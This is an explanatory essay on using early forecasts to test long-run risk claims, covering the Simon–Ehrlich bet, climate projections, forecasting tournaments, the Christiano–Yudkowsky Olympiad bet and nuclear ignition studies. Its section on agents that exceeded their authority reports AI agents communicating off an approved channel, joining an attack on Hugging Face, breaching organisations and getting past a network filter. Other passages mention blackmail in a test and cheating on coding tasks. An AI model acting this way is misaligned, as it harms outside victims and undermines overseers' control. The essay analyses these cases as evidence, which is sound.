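These periods overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 99 separate tests. For example, the periods starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten years. An earlier study that used only the ten separate decades of the twentieth century found that Simon would have won five of them. Pooley and Tupy, who reviewed prices up to 2019, defend Simon against the charge that he was merely lucky. But there are only about eleven separate decades to count, which is too few to estimate precisely how often either man should expect to win.

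How much the result should have changed anyone's mind about overpopulation depends on two uncertain links, from overpopulation to scarce metals and from scarce metals to high prices. The table shows the change for an onlooker who starts at 50%, using one set of assumed probabilities that makes the links weak and another that makes them strong.

| | Weak links | Strong links |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that metals grow scarcer in the 1980s if Ehrlich is right about overpopulation | 60% | 90% |
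| The same chance if he is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that prices fall if metals grow scarcer | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that prices fall if they don't | 60% | 70% |
| **Chance that prices fall if Ehrlich is right** | 48% | 25% |
| **Chance that prices fall if he is wrong** | 54% | 65% |
| Likelihood ratio against Ehrlich | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Credence in Ehrlich's view after the bet | 47% | 28% |

If Ehrlich is right, the chance that prices fall is 48%, the sum of 0.6 × 0.4 (metals grow scarcer) and 0.4 × 0.6 (they don't). With the weak links, waiting ten years changes the onlooker's estimate by three percentage points.

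The strong links fit the longer record less well, though someone who admires Simon may prefer them. Under those assumptions, if metals weren't growing scarcer during the twentieth century, as Simon believed, prices should have fallen in about 70% of the ten-year periods, but they fell in only 38%.

Ehrlich had already made a prediction that tested his view far better. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. Because the forecast was about the disaster itself, its failure is strong evidence against the claim that overpopulation was about to cause mass starvation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that overpopulation will cause mass starvation eventually.

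### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate scientists have published projections of global warming since around 1970, so there has been time to check them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It used only the years after publication because scientists often adjust a model until it reproduces past temperatures, so a good match with the past is not an independent test.

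Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. Hausfather and colleagues gave the projections an average skill score of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting that temperatures won't change.

A projection of this kind combines the physics of how much the planet warms for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences with a guess about how much gas people will emit. That guess depends on politics and economic growth, so scientists who understand the atmosphere perfectly can still get it wrong. The researchers therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance that these influences cause. On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

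The best-known example is the set of projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and halocarbons, a group that includes the gases that damage the ozone layer. When researchers corrected for this, his result was consistent with observations.

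Unlike the excuses that Anna and Ben could make after an inspection, this adjustment used the same formula for every projection, and it didn't always help. One projection from 1970 matched the observed warming but failed once the researchers allowed for forcing. Several others from the early 1970s matched partly because two mistakes cancelled out. They left out the time the ocean takes to warm up, which made their warming too fast, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. The newer models had fewer such accidental matches, and RealClimate (2019), a climate scientists' blog, concluded in its summary of the study that current models get things right "for mostly the right reasons".

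The early projections were also a demanding test, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. Suppose the modellers gave a 60% chance to warming in their projected range, and a rival who expected no lasting change gave it 10%. The warming that followed would favour the modellers by a likelihood ratio of 6. We can't multiply the ratios for all 17 projections together, though, because the projections rely on much the same physics and most cover the same decades.

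The link between early and late results is much stronger here than in the metals bet. Scientists will measure the same quantity in 2100 as they did in 2017, the average temperature of the Earth's surface, and physics they can check in other ways explains why it rises. They have to assume only that the relationship between forcing and warming will stay roughly the same. Hausfather and colleagues explain that this should hold while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has not warmed much. A sudden change, such as the collapse of an ocean current, could break the link. We can also learn very little from fifty years of good temperature projections about how many people a warmer climate would harm, which would need other predictions.

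### Good forecasters and good theories

Simon's victory could count as evidence in a different way, by showing that he was a better forecaster than Ehrlich. A person's forecasting record is evidence about anything they predict, though often weak evidence. A test of a theory is evidence about that theory no matter who believes it. Ben's excellent record of predicting elections would be a small reason to trust his opinion of the dam, but deep cracks would count against that opinion just as much as if he had no record.

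One bet is a poor measure of a person's skill, because even good forecasters are often wrong. But some people have made hundreds of forecasts that others have checked. If those who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones, their record could justify using their forecasts in place of an outcome we can't wait for.

Hardly anyone has studied this properly, because it takes decades. Open Philanthropy also found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. The best direct evidence comes from Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people how likely particular countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

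The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

score = (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Average score over all periods | Specialists | Others | Someone who always gave the true overall frequency |
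|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changing borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than they would have by always forecasting the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on nuclear weapons also clearly beat the other forecasters, and not simply by raising more alarms. When they put the chance that a country would go nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists on borders had no advantage.

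Everyone became less accurate as the period lengthened, but accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on the other topic, where specialists had an advantage in the early years. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use short-range results as a guide to long-range ones, but the comparison covers only two topics.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They chose from probabilities ten percentage points apart, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and they describe the period as placid.

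Getting from a short-range risk to a long-range one also takes some arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. If the chance of an event is f in each year and doesn't change, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century. Most of the forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened, and the specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the correct figures. Someone could be accurate about next year and badly wrong about the century just by failing to compound the risk.

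The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next 25 years. The specialists gave an average of 11% and the others gave 18%. No one used one, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores if there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. Someone who gives a rare disaster a lower probability than others do will have the better record until it happens, so that record is weak evidence that the lower probability was right.

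Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring, which penalizes this mistake more heavily. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of f scores −ln(f) if it happens, and lower scores are again better. If a disaster happened, someone who had given it 10% would score 2.3, and someone who had given it 1% would score 4.6. Under the Brier score, they would get 0.81 and 0.98, so the second mistake would look hardly worse than the first. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a better reason not to round small risks down to nothing, but we still can't tell who was right until a disaster happens.

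For the largest risks, nobody has yet found a connection between how well people forecast the near future and what they expect in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In Tetlock's group, the specialists and the others gave almost the same chance of nuclear war by 2097, 40% and 42%, so knowing that the specialists were better forecasters would hardly change our estimate of that risk.

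## What early predictions about AI have shown so far

Some forecasts of AI progress from 2021 and 2022 can now be checked, and most forecasters underestimated that progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, sets of questions researchers use to compare AI systems. They expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. Their predictions in a second contest, for 2023, were also too low.

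Accounts of these contests disagree about who did worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters were furthest off, and they kept underestimating progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts were further off than forecasters, but in the sentence it quotes, Steinhardt says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected. The first account also fits the results of a larger tournament.

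### Thirty-eight answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had been settled. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four results that AI systems later achieved, as reported by the institute. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters', which is the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

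| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

An onlooker should probably count these four results together as favouring the experts by 3 or 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1, but they largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved at nearly everything faster than people expected.

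Over all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. One reason is that the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. So the experts may have forecast AI better partly because they tend to expect their own field to advance quickly.

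Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as we would expect from Lewis's argument for averaging, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

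Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The data can rule out a strong link but not a moderate one. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and the margin is wider because many of the experts dropped out. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If its correlation with true skill is 0.5, a real correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would show up as only 0.15. For now, neither people who are worried about AI nor people who aren't can claim that better forecasters agree with them.

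More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

Opinions about timing have since changed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Institute's survey of its expert panel. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than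 the experts on every row of the table above. The Institute thinks the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Someone who has guessed too low for several years running has good reason to raise the next guess, as Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers did. But these forecasts concern how fast AI will improve, and a person can revise them a long way without changing their mind about whether AI will be dangerous.

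### Grading AI 2027

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, compared its story for 2025 with what had happened and judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the group had expected AI agents to solve 85% of a well-known set of software repair problems by mid-2025, but the best systems that summer solved about 75%. It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

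The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they had published the numbers beforehand, and they reported that progress had been slower than predicted. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 51, and the events predicted for December 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

The 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* are a fair test of the scenario's pace, but they can't test its catastrophe. The scenario has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and their AI kills almost everyone, and in the other they slow down in time and people survive. The two stories are identical until the autumn of 2027, so even a perfect score for 2025 would have supported both endings equally.

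### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A sharper test would need two people who disagree both about catastrophe and about something that will happen soon. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the economy gradually and visibly before it becomes extremely powerful, while Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden jump. In November 2021 they looked for an event in the next few years to which they gave different probabilities, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils.

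In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and when he didn't revise this, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

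In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* says the company tested it on that year's problems under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal result. One reader at first doubted that this met the terms of the bet, but another later reported that a prediction market on the question had settled on yes, with Christiano's agreement. Both companies' systems solved five of the six problems but failed the last and hardest, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

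Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. But Yudkowsky also thought that a gold medal was unlikely. A reader who put the chance at 30% and an early bettor who pushed the prediction market down to 40% both did better than he did. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had up to a year more information, gave it 2.3%.

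A hypothetical onlooker who trusts two views equally, one implying a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other 10%, would start with an estimate of 30%. These figures are invented and are not Yudkowsky's or Christiano's own estimates. The table shows how the result of the bet would change her estimate if the first view is paired with Yudkowsky's forecast and the second with Christiano's.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio for the first view | Trust in the first view | Chance of catastrophe |
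|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| No AI wins gold | 0.91 | 48% | 29% |
| An AI wins gold | 2 | 67% | 37% |
| An AI wins gold, but the onlooker thinks the forecasts barely reflect the two views | 1.05 | 51% | 30.5% |
| Three independent results as strong as the gold medal | 8 | 89% | 46% |

With the full ratio of 2, her trust in the two views goes from even to 2 to 1 in favor of the first, and her estimate of the risk rises from 30% to about 37%. Her estimate can never rise above 50%, however many bets turn out in the first view's favor, because the chance of catastrophe is only 50% even if that view is right.

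The fourth row comes from a reader who thought a ratio of 2 was far too generous because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He called the bet a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and success would have little economic effect. Gold medals therefore had little bearing on the real dispute, which was whether progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields. However, he said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of very sudden progress from 30% to 50%, and his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Each change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.

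Yudkowsky had proposed other tests, choosing events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the end was too close for that growth to happen, which would leave Yudkowsky very little time to use the money.

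### Searching for a better indicator

The Olympiad was the best test that two well-informed opponents could find in a long conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more organised search for such tests. The Forecasting Research Institute studied 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, whose long-run estimates hardly changed. It also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change those estimates.

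For eight weeks in 2023, each participant had a call every fortnight with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then suggest events that would change their own minds. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that got about an hour. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. (This meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The researchers then worked out the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen:

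risk if it doesn't happen = (risk now − chance of event × risk if it happens) ÷ (1 − chance of event)

For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 20% now and gives an event a 35% chance. If they would raise their estimate to 28% after the event happened, they must lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%, if it doesn't happen. The table gives the median answers for four of the events, with the concerned group's answer first in each cell. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit the formula.

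| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 17.8% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
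| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

The two sides disagreed most about how likely the last event was, but neither would learn anything about the risk from it. The median person on each side would also have learned nothing from whether American economic growth averages 4% a year. A solution to alignment would change the concerned group's minds dramatically, but both sides thought it equally unlikely. A useful indicator has to be an event that the two sides consider unequally likely and that would change minds about the risk, and few met both conditions.

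The first event was one of the best at narrowing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues named it after the group now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It would narrow the gap between the typical pair of opponents' estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

The small figure is not surprising. People can't expect evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 may be too early to reveal much about 2100, and that they may have missed better questions. They didn't ask how people would respond if several of the events happened together, and such a combination could matter much more than any single event.

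Measuring in percentage points also understates the effect this indicator could have. If evaluators reported all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The gap would still be about 24 points, but the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 and would prevent a harm of 1,000. It would save 1 on average at a risk of 0.1% and 10 at 1%, so it is only worth buying at the higher risk. The two sides could therefore agree on what to do while their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of 25.

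For each group, the most informative event that could happen before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their own estimates. The sceptics would not move at all in that case, but would move to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of important new evidence. Even so, both sides were willing to defer, as Lewis recommends, but to different people.

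The superforecasters earned their records mostly on subjects other than AI, and as a group they had expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035. This weakens an otherwise reasonable case for discounting the concerned side, which a reader made in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. He argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that can't persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe they are saving the world, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting a 2% risk.

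### Can anything count against doom?

Sceptics often complain that no early result could count against predictions of catastrophe. The fullest version of this complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. Matthew Barnett had earlier criticised Yudkowsky's account of Japan.

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI trained by present methods will end up with alien goals, and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. They ask for predictions about weaker systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that kills people. If the theory makes no such predictions, they argue, no data can refute it before the catastrophe. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make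 friendly, and treated this as compatible with their theory once it happened. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

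One reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can check it yet, and that the mistake is to hold such a claim with great confidence. Yudkowsky has long argued that predicting things in advance is a custom that keeps scientists honest, and that the laws of probability don't require it. His example is Darwin's theory, which mostly explained facts that people already knew and which they were right to accept, although he concedes that many of Darwin's early followers then went badly astray. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count.

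The most interesting reply to the objection that fears about AI can't be tested is that testing a view means comparing it with a rival. People who feared AI in 2010 made risky predictions compared with people who thought general-purpose AI was centuries away, but they have made few that differ from those of an optimist who also expects very capable AI soon. If these two camps expect the same things until the last moment, the optimist's view is just as hard to refute. This is a good reply when both sides make the same definite forecasts, but it doesn't excuse a theory that fits any result.

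Likelihood ratios can show how strongly an observation favours one theory over another. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's theory gives a 90% chance that today's chatbots will mostly behave well, and the optimists' theory gives 95%. Good behaviour is then very weak evidence against the pessimists. If chatbots had mostly behaved badly, that would have favoured the pessimists by 2 to 1. A few bad incidents among millions of good conversations are a different result, and they matter much only if one theory made them a good deal more likely than the other did. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and models that cheat on programming tasks. They can reasonably count these as support only if finding nothing of the kind would have counted against their theory.

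The optimists have the same problem. Barnett and colleagues say that all six examples look human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But people have done nearly everything, and AI models learn from what people write, so it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that they would have to call alien. For the examples to support a theory of "human drives", they need to say beforehand what would count against it. A human-like AI could also be dangerous, as a ruthless person with vastly more power than everyone else would be.

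Their other claim is easier to test. They argue that AI will pass through many stages between helpless and unstoppable, and that companies will find and fix faults along the way. They compare these stages to Microsoft, which is hard to control but can't conquer the world. As evidence, they cite the GPT models, which became far better at doing what users asked between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their theory should lose credibility if the same serious fault keeps coming back after companies have tried to fix it, or if outsiders regularly discover faults before the companies do.

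The participants in *Roots of Disagreement* met this standard better than the public debaters on either side. The sceptics named events that would make them about ten times as worried, such as two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group named events that would reassure them, such as a language model that no trick can persuade to describe violence but that still works well at other tasks. Their estimate of the risk would drop to 8% if somebody built one by 2030. So people can state the belief that AI will probably be catastrophic in a form that evidence could weaken.

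### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, several times broke into or contacted outside systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most tool-using work with its most capable models.

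The closest earlier forecasts with numbers are in *Roots of Disagreement*. The question about independent evaluators is still open, because they would have to find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and breaking into a company is not enough. The question about disabling an AI that seeks power is harder to judge. OpenAI contained its agents and paused some training, but people could argue for months over whether the agents were seeking power and whether a pause counts as disabling them. If a judge ruled that the event had happened, the concerned group would have given it a 30% chance, six times the sceptics' 5%. The median sceptic had said that such an event would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

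Most people in the wider debate can claim to have expected something like the July attack. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that AI would pursue things its makers never intended. But METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles reward hacking, in which an AI pursues a high score instead of the task's purpose, and Barnett and colleagues had listed that among the most plausible risks eight months earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares had also cited cheating on programming tasks as evidence for their own view, so the motive behind the attack doesn't favour either view by much.

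The agents' failure to hide is a little more informative. Barak expected some copies of an AI with bad intentions to act too soon and get caught. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did act, and people found out within days. Yudkowsky could answer that these agents had no plan to take over, so had no reason to wait. He may well be right, but then the attack is hardly evidence for his theory about AI that does have such a plan.

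The incidents bear most directly on the claim that companies will notice faults and fix them. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, and another agent got past them two months later. But the companies published what had happened, OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and the damage was far from catastrophic. If someone confident in step-by-step repair would have given a second escape within two months a 20% chance, and a doubter 60%, the escape favours the doubter's view by 3 to 1. Those figures are guesses made after the event, and both sides might well dispute them.

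They could avoid that dispute next time by writing down, before OpenAI resumes training, how likely they think another escape is within a year.

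## Checks on a judgment when the outcome cannot be observed

Written predictions help only if something happens soon that bears on the dispute. When nothing does, people can still check the reasoning behind a judgment. Engineers, physicists and forecasters have several methods for doing this, each of which misses some kinds of mistake.

### Two nuclear calculations

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist helping to plan the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might set fire to the air. If it made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, causing more to fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe concluded that this couldn't happen. In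 1946, a year after the first explosion, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret report.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compares the rates at which burning air would gain and lose energy. It gains energy as nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it as fast electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature, the fire goes out. Wherever a number was uncertain, the report exaggerates the danger. For example, it assumes that nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and always release the largest possible amount of energy.

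Even so, the losses were greater, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst temperature. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, about 100 billion degrees. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this was impossible without bombs far larger than any then under consideration. The three still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

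Later work has supported their conclusion. Laboratory measurements in the 1970s indicated that nitrogen nuclei fuse less than half as readily as the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, repeated the analysis and found that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so this was not a fully independent check, but he and Weaver published it for other physicists to examine.

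The designers of Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the fuel. Only 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, which the designers had dismissed but which supplied much of the energy. Checking their arithmetic would not have caught the error, because their equations left out the lithium-7 reaction.

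The 1946 report was safer partly because it looked for a worst case, so most mistakes in its numbers would not have changed its conclusion. Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, which an omission could easily throw off. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that they also calculated a maximum of 15 megatons, eleven days before the test, at the request of the scientists running it. The organisers used the maximum yield to plan protection for people and the most likely yield to plan protection for equipment. The scientist in charge kept aircraft even further away than the maximum required, which may have saved lives.

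Fallout still reached inhabited islands and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for the weapons laboratory and a defence agency, argue that the same would have happened at the predicted yield, because the cloud would have been nearly as large. If they are right, the margin on the yield protected people from the mistake in the predicted yield but not from the mistake in the forecast of where the fallout would land.

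Recalculation mainly helps people with the skill to do it, but an outsider can ask for it. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned in print that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He was wrong, and other physicists responded with rebuttals and some scorn. But his request that someone repeat the calculation on a modern computer seems to have led to the 1979 study.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

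Arthur Compton, another leader of the wartime project, reportedly said it should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The story, which Nautilus takes from a 1959 magazine article, may not be accurate. Even if a physicist had calculated a chance that low, the number would have been hard to rely on, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually much greater.

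Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand:

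P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about 1/1,000,000

The total is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the report's own calculation would hardly change the total.

One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Safety reports can be flawed too. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State started a new particle collider, physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists had not allowed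 for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but nobody had that estimate when the collider started.

The least certain number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a million in the example, the total chance of disaster would be only two in a billion.

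Their paper also makes a mistake in blaming Lord Kelvin's wrong age for the Earth on his ignorance of radioactivity, although Perry had found the more important error. They allow for being wrong about their main point. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take the report's one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the total probability is still about one in ten million.

The formula raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. The table applies it to two invented arguments about AI catastrophe. If either argument fails, the estimate returns to 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023.

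| | Argument for safety | Argument for doom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | 0.01% | 99% |
| Total, if the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed | 0.5% | 90% |
| Total, if it has a 50% chance of being flawed | 2.5% | 52% |

An outsider can use this check almost as well as an expert, because she can estimate how often arguments of a certain kind fail even if she can't follow them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to courts, whose judges can't redo the physics. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even without knowing physics, a judge can doubt that any human argument is that reliable. But a dissenter has to apply the formula to her own argument too, and usually fewer people have checked hers for mistakes.

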